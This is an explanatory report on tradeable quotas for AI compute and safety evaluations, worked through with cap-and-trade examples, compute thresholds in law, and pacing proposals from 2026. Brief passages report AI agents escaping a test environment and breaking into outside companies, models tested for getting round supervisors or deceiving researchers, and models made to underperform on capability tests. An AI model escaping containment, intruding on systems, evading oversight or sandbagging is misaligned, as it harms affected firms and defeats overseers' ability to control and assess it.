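# Tradeable quotas on AI compute and safety evaluations, and how numerical targets are gamed

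## How tradeable quotas work and what they would count in AI

A tradeable quota is a legal limit or duty that its holder may pass to someone else for money. The government sets an amount and lets firms settle among themselves who does what. Governments have used such quotas to limit air pollution and fish catches, and to get energy companies to insulate more homes and banks to lend more to small farmers. Some writers have proposed using them for artificial intelligence (AI), where regulators would count the computing power that goes into a model or the amount of safety testing it receives. No government appears to run such a scheme for AI, so most of the evidence on how one would work comes from other fields.

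### The basic trade

Suppose two factories each release 20 tonnes of a pollutant a year, and the government wants to cut the total from 40 tonnes to 20. The simplest rule is to make each factory cut 10 tonnes. The first can do this for $10 a tonne, but the second has older equipment and pays $50 a tonne, so the rule costs 10 × $10 + 10 × $50 = $600. If the first factory cut all 20 tonnes, the total would fall by the same amount for $200.

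A government could order this if it knew both factories' costs, but it rarely does, and the first factory would object to making the second's cuts without payment. Cap-and-trade solves both problems. The government issues 20 permits, each good for one tonne, gives 10 to each factory and forbids any release without a permit. The second factory will pay up to $50 for a permit, since that is what it saves by not cutting a tonne, and the first will sell for anything above $10. If they settle on $30, the first factory spends $200 on cutting all 20 tonnes, earns $300 from selling its 10 permits and ends $100 ahead, where the plain rule would have left it $100 behind. The second pays $300 for permits instead of $500 for cuts. Each is $200 better off, which accounts for the $400 saved.

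In practice, cutting costs more as a firm runs out of easy cuts, so one firm seldom makes them all. If C₁(a) is what the first firm pays to cut *a* tonnes and C₂(b) is what the second pays to cut *b*, a given total is cheapest to reach when the next tonne would cost both firms the same, so that C₁′(a) = C₂′(b) = p, where p is the permit price. Each firm reaches this point on its own by cutting until the next tonne would cost more than a permit. The economist Thomas Crocker proposed such a market for air pollution in 1966, and John Dales worked one out for water pollution in his 1968 book *Pollution, Property and Prices*. Both saw that the regulator would not need to learn every polluter's costs.

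Trading is a good substitute for the plain rule only if it matters little where the pollution comes from, because after the trade all the remaining pollution comes from the second factory. For carbon dioxide the location hardly matters, since the gas mixes through the whole atmosphere and a tonne does the same harm wherever it is emitted. This is one reason the European Union could build a continent-wide carbon market. Location matters much more for soot, because the second factory's neighbours get as much as before under trading, when the plain rule would have halved it. Much of the disagreement about trading in AI is over whether computing power is more like carbon dioxide or soot in this respect.

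### Permits and obligations

The factories hold tradeable permits, which are rights to do a limited amount of something harmful or risky, under a cap on the total for all parties. A tradeable obligation is a duty to do a set amount of something useful. The government sets a minimum for each party, and a party that falls short may pay another that has exceeded its own. If the law requires each energy company to insulate 1,000 homes, one company might insulate 600 and buy certificates for the other 400 from a rival that insulated 1,400.

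Permit schemes and obligation schemes save money in the same way, but they fail differently because the government issues permits while sellers produce certificates. A permit scheme can fail if factories release more than they report or if the government issues too many permits. An obligation scheme can fail if certificates are awarded for insulation that is too thin, or that the owner was about to install anyway, in which case the scheme has paid for nothing new (economists call this a lack of additionality). Buyers have little reason to check, since a poor certificate meets their obligation as well as a good one and probably costs less. A permit scheme therefore depends on accurate metering and a tight cap, and an obligation scheme on inspection of what it credits. A limit on the computing power used to train AI would be a permit scheme, while a required amount of safety testing would be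 an obligation scheme if developers could buy it from one another.

### Who gets the permits

A cap sets the total but not who starts with the permits, and that choice can move a great deal of money. Governments have three main ways to hand out permits and one main way to carry them over time.

If the government auctioned the permits and they sold for $30 each, the second factory would buy all 20, the treasury would collect $600, and the first factory would still make all the cuts. In a market without dominant firms or heavy trading costs, the initial allocation of permits affects who pays but not how much each firm cuts.

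Free allocation by past use, often called grandfathering, gives each firm permits in proportion to what it used during an earlier base period. Established firms like it, which makes a scheme easier to pass. Newcomers have to buy what their rivals received for free, and any firm that expects the scheme has a reason to use more during the base period. In AI, the largest share would go to the companies that had trained the largest models.

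Output-based allocation ties free permits to current production. A steel mill that receives half a permit per tonne gets 50 permits for making 100 tonnes and 100 permits for making 200. The mill still gains by running cleaner, because it can sell the permits it does not need. But the number of permits grows with the industry's output unless the government keeps lowering the rate, so the scheme limits pollution per tonne of steel, and total pollution can rise.

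Banking lets a firm keep unused permits for a later year, which rewards early cuts and steadies the price. But if firms spend a few years using fewer permits than the cap allows, they can save enough to legally exceed a later year's cap.

### Compute and evaluations as units

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, distinguishes two common meanings of "compute", the hardware itself and the amount of calculation the hardware performs for a task. Training compute is compute in the second sense, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single piece of arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point. Pistillo and colleagues compare this total to the distance a car has travelled, whereas a chip's speed is a rate, measured in FLOP per second.

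The totals 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP recur in legislation. Ten thousand chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and achieve 40% of that in practice, would need about 29 days to reach the lower total and about 290 days to reach the higher one.

Training compute appeals to regulators because, as Pistillo and colleagues note, developers cannot train a model without it, and it can be estimated before training and verified afterwards. It also loosely tracks what a model can do. Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* adds that cloud companies already meter and bill it, and proposes tradeable compute permits. But a count of training compute leaves out inference, the running of a model after training. A developer who trains a model and then runs a million copies of it has used no more training compute than one who trains the same model and never runs it.

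A safety evaluation tests whether a model has dangerous abilities, whether it behaves dangerously, or whether its safeguards hold. Testers might check whether a model can give useful help to someone building a biological weapon, whether it tries to get round its supervisors when it has the chance, or whether they can talk it out of its refusals. Evaluations are harder to count than tonnes or FLOP because they have no natural unit. One may be a set of multiple-choice questions that a computer marks in minutes, while another may occupy a team of specialists for weeks. Before a government could require "ten evaluations", or let one company sell an evaluation to another, it would have to define what counts as one.

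### Compute thresholds in law

Several laws already use compute thresholds. The EU AI Act, adopted in June 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP carries "systemic risk". The model's provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. The Commission can change this threshold. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Developers of models above it must publish information about those models and report critical safety incidents, and developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has the same 10²⁶ threshold and similar duties.

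Pistillo and colleagues trace the first working threshold to President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked on returning to office. California's governor vetoed a stricter predecessor of SB 53 in 2024.

All three current laws impose duties on companies that cross a compute threshold, but none rations compute. Suppose three companies each plan a training run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Under a threshold of 10²⁶, all three may go ahead if they take on the duties, and so may any other company. Under a yearly cap of 5 × 10²⁶ for the whole industry, only two of the runs fit, and the third company must wait, shrink its run or buy permits from the others. Pistillo and colleagues defend thresholds only as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", and want a mechanism for updating them. They caution that compute does not capture every risk and that better algorithms can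 reduce the amount a given ability requires. These objections weigh more heavily against a cap, because a cap in the wrong unit would determine who may build what, while a misplaced threshold sends inspectors to the wrong models or misses some.

### What happens to a number under pressure

Compute and evaluation counts are both proxies. A government would regulate them in place of the danger it cares about because it can count them. Proxies tend to become less reliable when they are used this way. The British economist Charles Goodhart, writing in 1975 about attempts to steer the economy through the money supply, said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once "pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The American psychologist Donald Campbell wrote in a 1976 essay on judging social programmes that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make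 decisions, the more the indicator is subject to "corruption pressures", and the more apt it is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

Goodhart's law and Campbell's law describe different kinds of damage, though people often treat them as the same law. For example, the manager of a telephone helpline might notice that the best staff finish their calls quickly, and start paying a bonus for short calls. Staff then learn to transfer difficult callers or cut them off. The manager can no longer use short calls to identify good staff, which is Goodhart's point. Callers with difficult problems also get worse help than they did before anyone measured the calls, which is Campbell's point.

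A compute cap would reward developers for getting more ability out of each FLOP, and a required number of evaluations would reward them for finding cheap ones. How strong these effects would be is an empirical question. Making the quotas tradeable would not remove either incentive. If anything, it would add to the pressure, because every unit a firm could remove from its count or add to its credits would be worth money.

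### The debate on pacing in 2026

Limits on AI development became a mainstream political subject in the second half of 2026. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers released an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", which had 1,134 signatures when Stan reported on it in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026). The letter called on the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, the use of AI to build more AI.

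Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, took up the phrase in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because a more capable group of agents, as badly behaved as OpenAI's, could do catastrophic damage. He proposed outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, including limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and finally coordination between governments worldwide. He said pacing does not mean halting training. At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out five principles for legislation, including "speed limits" on AI systems that build their successors. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes one of these limits as a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company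 may use a powerful new model to develop the next. Such a wait would apply to each company separately, so companies would have nothing to trade.

There is little agreement on what quantity a government would limit. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, define pacing by capability, as moderating when AI systems above a specified level appear in a given jurisdiction. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* treats restrictions on inputs and methods, such as limits on compute or automated AI research, as the most representative version. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that "no one knows what that means" and warns that policymakers who find no worked-out mechanism will turn to a flawed one. A compute cap is appealing in that situation because compute is the only candidate that already has a unit.

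The US government's response up to early December 2026 consisted of voluntary commitments. In late September, when the president received AI executives at the White House, the Speaker of the House promised "steady hands" and no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). The companies signed an accord on internal controls. On December 3, officials met the signatories to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company is to have an external auditor by the end of the year, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. None of the dates CNA lists concerns how much compute a company may use.

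The most drastic bill in Congress, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought it unlikely to pass that Congress. Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reports that the pause would cover systems trained on more than 10²⁵ operations, but the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives no figure. If Landes is right, the threshold that triggers extra duties in the EU would trigger a temporary ban under the bill, again with no permits to buy.

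The November elections changed the odds somewhat. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, count Democratic majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate from January. They also cite a report that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the proposed FRONTIER Act to add audits of AI systems that help build new models, and to override only those state laws that are less strict. A broader override could displace the thresholds in California and New York. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, found state and industry representatives still divided in December over whether federal law should override state laws. The president opposes a binding federal limit, and Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, puts the votes needed to override a veto at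 67 in the Senate and 290 in the House. Even if every Democrat voted for a cap on compute, overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican members of the House.

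## The case for tradeable compute permits

A binding cap on compute has little support in Washington, but several writers have designed ways for developers to trade permits under one. Christoph would cap the compute used in the riskiest training runs. Others would cap the number of AI chips and robots a country may build, or the electricity that companies may use to run finished models. All these designs borrow from carbon markets but serve different purposes, so an argument for one often doesn't support the others.

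### Permits weighted by risk

Christoph is a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School. The World Economic Forum published his article in February 2026 and lists tradeable compute permits among his research subjects, but he does not appear to have published a longer paper on them. The article gives no figures for the cap, permit price or penalties, so the numbers in the examples here are invented.

A regulator would first decide which training runs are high-stakes, using compute thresholds together with other signs of what a model can do. It would then cap all developers' total compute for such runs in a given period. Developers would need permits, counted in units of compute, and could trade them. Christoph mentions auctions, so developers would presumably buy at least some permits from the government. By contrast, a ban on every system above a set amount of compute, as in *An international treaty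 to implement a global compute cap*, would give developers nothing to trade.

Independent evaluators would then examine each developer and assign it a risk weight, which would raise or lower the number of permits it needs per unit of compute. Suppose one permit covers 10²⁴ FLOP and costs $1 million, and two developers each plan a run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At a weight of 1, each needs 200 permits. If the evaluators give the more careful developer a weight of 0.8 and the other a weight of 1.5, the first needs 160 permits and the second needs 300, so the second pays $140 million more for the same amount of compute. The second could save $100 million by improving its safeguards enough to lower its weight to 1, and would gain if the improvements cost less than that.

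If permits cost *p* per FLOP, a run of *x* FLOP with weight *w* costs *pwx* in permits, and lowering the weight by Δ*w* saves *px*Δ*w*. The saving is largest for the largest runs, which is what a regulator would want. But if the government issued more permits than developers wanted, the price would fall towards zero and a lower weight would save almost nothing, however well the evaluators did their job. Christoph recalls that the European Union issued too many carbon permits at first and that their price crashed.

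Carbon markets also use weights. The European scheme counts a tonne of nitrous oxide as more than 200 tonnes of carbon dioxide because it traps more heat. That weight is based on physics and is the same for every factory, whereas an AI developer's weight would depend on a judgement about that developer, who could dispute it or try to influence it.

Risk weights also reduce the amount of compute permits allow when they move from a safer developer to a more dangerous one. If the careful developer in the example gives up 10²⁶ FLOP of training, it frees 80 permits. The careless one can buy them, but at its weight of 1.5 they cover only about 5.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This partly answers the worry that compute is like soot, where it matters who ends up with the remaining pollution, although a weight based on safeguards might still fail to account for the danger of one company holding most of the permits.

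The drawback is that the cap no longer fixes how much compute the industry uses. A regulator that issued 500 permits would allow 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at a weight of 1, but 10²⁷ FLOP if every developer earned a weight of 0.5. This is reasonable if the weights are accurate, because the cap then limits risk. If evaluators become lenient, they loosen the cap, as issuing more permits would. Bank regulators face the same difficulty with the risk weights they put on loans. Christoph sets no lower bound on the weights and does not say who would correct them.

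For enforcement, he relies on random audits and penalties that rise with repeated offences. He wants the regulator to "make compliance cheaper than evasion" without watching every run as it happens. A developer that hides compute requiring 100 permits saves $100 million. If auditors check one run in five and always find hidden compute when they look, the penalty has to exceed $500 million to make cheating unprofitable. Rising penalties deter a firm that expects to be caught several times, but do less to deter a developer that trains one very large model a year and badly wants to finish it before its rivals. Fining a firm afterwards also suits carbon better than AI, because one unreported tonne adds very little to global warming, while one unreported training run could produce the model the scheme was meant to prevent.

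Christoph would spend the auction revenue on auditors, evaluation facilities and public-benefit safety work in countries that lack them. He argues that most of the world has to accept AI on terms set by the few countries that control chips and cloud services. He also suggests that groups of countries recognise one another's audits, so that developers don't have to repeat them. But the money would go first to whichever government held the auction, and he does not explain why the United States, where most of the largest developers are based, would send it abroad.

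### Why count compute, and why trade it

The case for trading starts from the failure of voluntary measures. Christoph counts more than 60 countries with national AI strategies and hundreds of companies that have signed safety commitments, and argues that neither has changed what developers gain or lose by taking risks. A permit price would change that by making poor safeguards cost money.

The case for counting compute is older. GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* explains that a model's performance at its training task improves predictably with more compute, and that developers made the greatest breakthroughs in language, protein folding and Go by using huge amounts of it. Christoph adds that this takes data centres, power and water on a scale that governments can see. He cites an International Energy Agency estimate that the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours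 of electricity in 2024 and could use more than 945 by 2030, roughly as much as Japan. Those figures cover all data centres, including those that stream films and store photographs. They show that the industry is hard to hide, but a regulator would still have to work out how many FLOP a particular training run used.

Trading itself appeals to him for two reasons. A regulator that handed out compute directly would have to judge whose project deserved it, whereas in a market developers reveal how much they value it by bidding. A price can also keep working as technology changes, when a detailed rulebook would go out of date. But the developer that bids most is the one that expects the most profit, possibly because it is closest to a breakthrough that the regulator would rather delay.

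His evidence that trading works is the European carbon market, where covered emissions have fallen by roughly 47%. Trading accounts for only part of that fall, because the 2008 financial crisis and subsidies for wind and solar power also contributed.

Christoph acknowledges several weaknesses. He writes that compute is not itself a harm and that permits would be one layer alongside evaluations, incident reports and rules for particular uses. Regulators would struggle to define a high-stakes run, and the monitoring could become a tool for government surveillance of private research. Developers might also split their work into pieces that fall below the threshold, and permits would give them more reason to do so than current law does. A developer that passed off a run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP as three smaller ones would escape some publishing and reporting duties in California. Under the permit scheme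 in the example, it would also save $200 million.

Christoph does not think these problems are reasons to give up, because "imperfect pricing still outperforms no pricing at all". This is easier to accept for carbon than for compute. Even a low carbon price makes it more expensive to emit carbon, which is the harmful act, whereas a compute price makes only one ingredient of AI development more expensive, and developers can respond by finding better algorithms that need less of it. If they reach the same dangerous ability with half the compute, the price has changed their method but may not have delayed them much. The argument therefore depends on how easily developers can do without compute, which he does not estimate.

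Other advocates of markets in AI governance would rely on insurance, auditing, procurement and due diligence, without a cap on compute. In *AI Governance through Markets*, Tomei and colleagues (2025) argue that these can reduce risk while helping the industry grow. An insurer can charge a careless developer more, and a large customer such as a government can refuse to buy from one that fails an audit. They expect policymakers to build up these markets with subsidies and common standards. They cite a forecast that the business of reducing AI risk will be worth $276 billion by 2030, but this estimates how much firms may spend, not how much risk will fall. Their argument supports the risk weights in Christoph's scheme, because his evaluators would need the kind of independent auditing industry they describe. It supports the permits less, because insurers and customers can reward good safeguards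 without a limit on total compute.

A market in compute would not limit its supply either. Bloomberg's *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* (2025) reports that the economist Paul Milgrom, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on auctions, has joined a company that builds electronic exchanges, with the aim of creating such a market. Buyers would trade the use of chips much as they trade oil. A high price would encourage suppliers to increase the quantity by building more data centres, whereas under a cap it would only move existing permits around. Milgrom's earlier work on radio spectrum is closer to a permit auction, because governments sell rights to a quantity of spectrum that buyers cannot increase.

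### Permits for chips and robots

The most ambitious proposal for tradeable compute would limit the machines themselves. It appears in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, by Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The scenario is a recommendation, not a prediction. Most of it concerns direct limits on AI research, but it also includes a cap-and-trade scheme for the economic boom that follows.

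*Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, quotes the main terms. The participating countries confine AI-run industry to special economic zones, which they monitor much as they do data centres. They limit growth in total production of robots and compute to fourfold a year. By 2032 the United States has a cap of 80 million robots and chips equivalent to 5 billion H100s, the Nvidia chip that AI developers often use to measure compute. Demand is so strong that a permit for one robot costs about $200,000.

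Five billion H100s, each running at 40% of a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, would together perform about 6 × 10³¹ operations in a year, enough for about 600,000 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. A cap of that size could not stop anyone from training a dangerous model, and the scenario relies on limits on research to do that. The hardware cap addresses the danger that a large stock of machines would pose if the agreement collapsed. Countries with billions of chips could then race to superintelligence much faster than they could have without the agreement, and countries with many robots could quickly rebuild chip factories that their rivals had destroyed.

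How tight the cap would be is somewhat uncertain. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, describe compute cap-and-trade as holding growth to one doubling a year. Over five years, a yearly doubling multiplies a quantity by 32, while fourfold yearly growth multiplies it by 1,024. The two growth rates may refer to different things, since in the scenario American output grows by a little over 80% a year, close to a doubling, while production of chips and robots grows faster.

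The permits also raise money for people who lose their jobs. Rodriguez and Cox say the proceeds pay for a citizens' dividend, at a time when only 8% of Americans still work. The dividend is $45,000 in 2032, according to the LessWrong review. If the US government sold 80 million robot permits at $200,000 each, it would collect $16 trillion, enough to pay $45,000 to each of 340 million residents. It would collect less if the robots already in use kept their old permits, though it could also sell permits for chips.

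Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, explain why permits could become so valuable. They argue that once AI can do every essential task, the economy can add software almost without limit, growth depends on physical capital such as compute and robots, and most income goes to whoever owns that capital. Their survey of ways to share this income includes state-issued compute and robot permits, but they prefer giving everyone a stake in the capital or taxing it to fund a basic income. A cap would increase the scarcity on which this income depends, so a government that gave permits away would be making a very large gift to the owners of chips and robots.

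Agreeing on each country's share may be harder than running the market. The LessWrong review points out that equal shares per person would erode China's lead in robots, while the United States would object to shares based on how many robots each country already has. Negotiators would also have to define a robot. The reviewer expects job losses to create pressure for a robot cap in the United States before 2031, at least a year earlier than in the scenario, and expects less pressure on the Chinese government to match it. He suggests leaving robots out of the main agreement for the first year or two.

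Someone who gathered enough ordinary computers could also train AI outside the monitored data centres. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that this is impractical for now, because it would take 5 to 10% of the world's consumer hardware and others would notice. Under the scenario, if production of consumer chips looked likely to reach about twice its current level, cap-and-trade would expand to cover them, or manufacturers would have to redesign them so that they cannot train AI.

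### A cap on running models

Two researchers published a scheme in January 2026, and revised it in May, that would cap inference but not training. They want to reduce the energy AI companies waste and help smaller firms and universities compete with companies that can afford ever more chips. They do not aim to prevent catastrophes. They think a cap on all FLOP would be harsh and unrealistic and would damage frontier research, which Christoph wants to ration.

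Under their scheme, each company that uses more than a set number of FLOP receives free allowances for the power it may use each year to run models for consumers. It can sell the allowances it does not need or keep them for later years, and it pays a heavy penalty if it exceeds them. The number that each company receives is

A = O × B × C.

Here O is the company's output, measured in FLOP. B is a benchmark for the energy a FLOP should take, based on the most efficient companies. C is an assistance factor, normally 1, which the government can raise for a company that generates clean energy or lower for one that has broken the rules or abused a monopoly. If the company's own energy use per FLOP is E, its allowances cover F = A/E FLOP.

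A company with an output of 1,000 units, a benchmark of 1 and an assistance factor of 1 receives 1,000 allowances. If it needs only 0.8 units of energy per FLOP, these cover 1,250 units of output, and it can sell any allowances it doesn't use. If it needs 1.25, they cover only 800, and it has to buy more or run its models less. The scheme therefore rewards efficiency. It does less for small competitors, because a company with 1% of the industry's output receives only about 1% of the allowances. Universities and start-ups below the size threshold would receive none.

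A cap on inference alone might also push compute into training. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes Anthropic describing its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it moves among research, model development, customers and internal use. It also cites the 2026 accounts of one frontier developer, which spent at least 73% of its compute budget on something other than serving paying customers. If other developers spend in similar proportions, the cap would not cover most of their compute, and any chips it freed could go to training larger models. Christoph's cap has the opposite gap, because it would not limit how many copies of a finished model a developer runs.

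The two researchers offer a proof that their scheme reduces computation. They suppose that a company gains from using more FLOP, but by less and less each time. If it uses *x* FLOP, its model's remaining error is 1/xᵏ, where *k* is a positive number, and each FLOP costs *a*. The company wants the lowest total of error and cost. It keeps adding FLOP until the next one would cost more than the improvement is worth, and ends up using

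x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)).

Now let it buy and sell allowances at a price of *b* per FLOP. Every FLOP it uses is one it could have sold, so the true cost of a FLOP rises from *a* to *a* + *b*, and its use falls to

x = (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1)).

With k = 1 and a = b = 0.01, use falls from 10 to 7.07, or by about 29%.

### Testing the proof

This report adds the following checks, which are not in the proposal. They keep the same values of *k*, *a* and *b* except where the price has to change.

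The proof takes the price of an allowance as given, although in a real market the price depends on how many allowances there are. Suppose all companies are alike and each receives allowances for 10 units of FLOP. At a price of 0.01, each would use 7.07 and try to sell the other 2.93. With no buyers, the price would drop to zero and every company would go back to using 10. The price would settle at 0.01 only if the government gave each company allowances for just 7.07 units, so the smaller allocation causes both the reduction and the price.

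This also affects the proposal's claim that a company can be better off under the scheme if its allocation is large enough. With these numbers, a company gains if it receives more than about 8.3 units. But it gains by selling permits to other companies, and if all the companies are identical, they can't all be sellers.

A more serious problem is that the proof treats F, the amount of FLOP a company's allowances cover, as fixed, whereas under the allocation rule F depends on O, the company's own use. If the government immediately updates O to equal current use *x*, then F = xBC/E. The company has allowances for x(BC/E − 1) FLOP left to sell, or must buy the shortfall if this is negative. Each FLOP it uses still takes up an allowance but also brings it BC/E new ones, so *b* becomes b(1 − BC/E) in the formula for use under trading.

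If a company is more efficient than the benchmark, BC/E is above 1 when C = 1. Each FLOP then earns more allowances than it uses, so the scheme pays the company to compute more. At BC/E = 1.25, its use rises from 10 to 11.55. For a less efficient company with BC/E = 0.9, use falls only from 10 to 9.53, instead of to the promised 7.07.

| How the government sets the allocation | BC/E | Net cost per FLOP | FLOP used |
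|---|---|---|---|
| No scheme | – | 0.0100 | 10.00 |
| Fixed in advance, as in the proof | any | 0.0200 | 7.07 |
| By current use | 0.90 | 0.0110 | 9.53 |
| By current use | 1.00 | 0.0100 | 10.00 |
| By current use | 1.25 | 0.0075 | 11.55 |
| By average use over the past two years | 0.90 | 0.0122 | 9.06 |
| By average use over the past two years | 1.25 | 0.0092 | 10.45 |

The last two rows allow for a delay in receiving allowances. The researchers mention that the European Union bases free carbon permits on a two-year rolling average of output. Under such an average, a company that uses an extra FLOP this year receives half the resulting allowances next year and half the year after. The table assumes that the company values $1 today the same as $1.10 in one year or $1.21 in two years. The delay weakens the incentive to compute more but does not remove it. A company that plans further ahead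 or can borrow cheaply will respond more strongly.

The scheme would still reward efficiency, but it would not always reduce computation and could raise energy use. If the government allocated permits by current use, an efficient company that uses 0.8 units of energy per FLOP would increase its energy use from 8 units to about 9.2.

The researchers expect the benchmark to tighten as companies become more efficient, which could in principle bring the total down. But Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used to train and run frontier models doubles every six months. If inference grows at that pace, O quadruples every year, and the government would have to cut the benchmark by three-quarters each year just to keep the number of allowances constant.

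The government could avoid the problem by grandfathering the allowances, as the proof in effect assumes, but that would favour established companies when the scheme is meant to help their smaller rivals. It could also auction the allowances, but the researchers chose free allocation because they feared companies would move abroad to avoid paying.

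## The case for limits and minimum shares that cannot be traded

Trading lets one company do less because another has done more. That works for carbon dioxide emissions, but one AI developer's care doesn't make another's dangerous model any safer. Several proposals therefore bind each developer separately. The most detailed comes from the AI Futures Project, and others would put limits in a treaty, the budget of each training run or the chips themselves.

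### Why one developer's testing does not cover another's

No aviation authority would let an airline skip its safety inspections by paying a rival to inspect the rival's planes twice. The number of inspections would stay the same, but nobody would have checked the first airline's planes. Likewise, testing one AI model reveals little about a model that another company has trained with different data and methods.

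Suppose two companies of equal size would each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if they did no safety work, and each halves its risk with every 12.5% of its compute that it spends on safety work. If both must spend 25%, each has a risk of 2.5%, and the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.975², or about 4.9%. If one instead spends nothing and pays the other to spend 50%, the total amount of safety work is the same, but their risks are 10% and 0.6%, and the combined chance is about 10.6%.

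This example assumes that safety work helps only the company that does it, which is roughly true of tests and safeguards but less so of research. If both companies could fully use whatever either one discovered, each would benefit from the combined 50% and have a risk of 0.6%, no matter who did the work. The case against trading is therefore strong for evaluations and weaker for research that everyone can read.

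A breach of a limit on training could also be hard to contain. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers a regime in which states ban training above a compute threshold, track the production of AI chips and restrict research that would make the threshold less effective. People could keep running existing models, on the grounds that none is catastrophically dangerous. If someone trained a catastrophically dangerous model, governments would also have to monitor inference, down to small clusters of chips, which might be too difficult. Restraint by other developers would not undo the breach, because anyone who obtained the new model could run it.

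### Minimum shares of compute

Lifland and colleagues wrote the AI Futures Project's proposal in "the better part of a week" in August 2026 and call it tentative. It would require each frontier company to use at least 70% of its compute to run models for outside customers and at least 25% for published safety research. A company with 100,000 chips would use at least 70,000 for customers and 25,000 for safety, leaving at most 5,000 for training and improving its models. The customer share would let the company keep earning money while that work slowed down.

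These are minimums for each company, and the proposal has no provision for trading them. The paper also lists other ways a government could steer AI development, such as absolute limits, taxes and subsidies, but trading is not among them.

The shares would greatly change the business. The frontier developer whose 2026 accounts Gan cites spent at most 27% of its compute budget on serving paying customers, so it would have to multiply that share by about two and a half. The increase would be smaller if free users also counted as customers.

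Lifland and colleagues expect some safety research to also improve capabilities. In their modelling, they count this as another 5% of compute, so about 10% in total would go towards more capable models. But a percentage does not limit the amount of compute. If a company's compute doubled every six months, 10% of it would equal all of its compute today in about 20 months. Lifland and colleagues want the government to measure what the best models can do and adjust the minimums in response.

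They also admit that fixed shares would delay development mostly while AI is still relatively weak. They would rather have the delay later, when the danger is greater and AI can do more of the safety work itself. They would therefore eventually prefer a limit on the risk each company poses, if assessors could measure it well enough.

Two of their other options also apply to each company separately. The government could raise the customer share to 100%, which would amount to a pause and leave chips without customers idle. Or it could allow companies to use AI in their research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. The authors are confident that strict limits would be worthwhile once AI can fully automate software engineering, for which their median estimates range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about imposing strict limits now, but all want to start with a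 moderate trial, and they particularly recommend a safety share of 5 to 20%.

They foresee several ways around the rules. An outside firm could buy access to a developer's model, use it to produce training data and sell the data back, so compute counted as customer service would help build the next model. A developer could also train on records of its customers' conversations. The authors would have companies agree to do neither. During a full pause, companies might still stockpile training data, and their engineers would keep making models cheaper to run. Companies might also make their models underperform in capability tests to avoid higher minimums. The authors would rely mainly on outside auditors with extensive access inside each company, though they think whistleblowers might be enough if the penalties were harsh.

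### Publication instead of judgement

The safety share needs a rule for what counts as safety research. A regulator would find this hard to judge, because the company knows more about its own work and most projects improve both safety and capabilities. For example, a study of how a model reasons might help researchers catch it deceiving them and make it better at mathematics.

Lifland and colleagues would avoid most of these judgements by requiring companies to publish what they do with the safety share. Suppose a company uses $10 million of this compute to find a cheaper way to train models. It bears the whole cost, but its rivals can use the published method for free. It would do better to keep such work within the 5% whose results it doesn't have to publish. Auditors then mainly have to check that companies have published their results, and everyone else can look for obvious abuses.

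Publication also makes the research less useful. The most relevant safety experiments use a company's newest models and the code behind them, which the company least wants its rivals to see. If it had to publish everything, it might experiment on older or simpler systems, and the results might not apply to the models it sells.

As a compromise, the authors would start with a share of about 5%, small enough to do little harm even if companies spent all of it on capabilities. Companies would have to publish all results and most of their code, but could withhold agreed exceptions, such as code that reveals how a model is built. Researchers could ask the auditors to let them withhold more, and the auditors would make sure that any advance in capabilities was still published. The government would adjust the rules until the work seemed to improve safety without adding too much to capabilities,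 then raise the share towards 25%.

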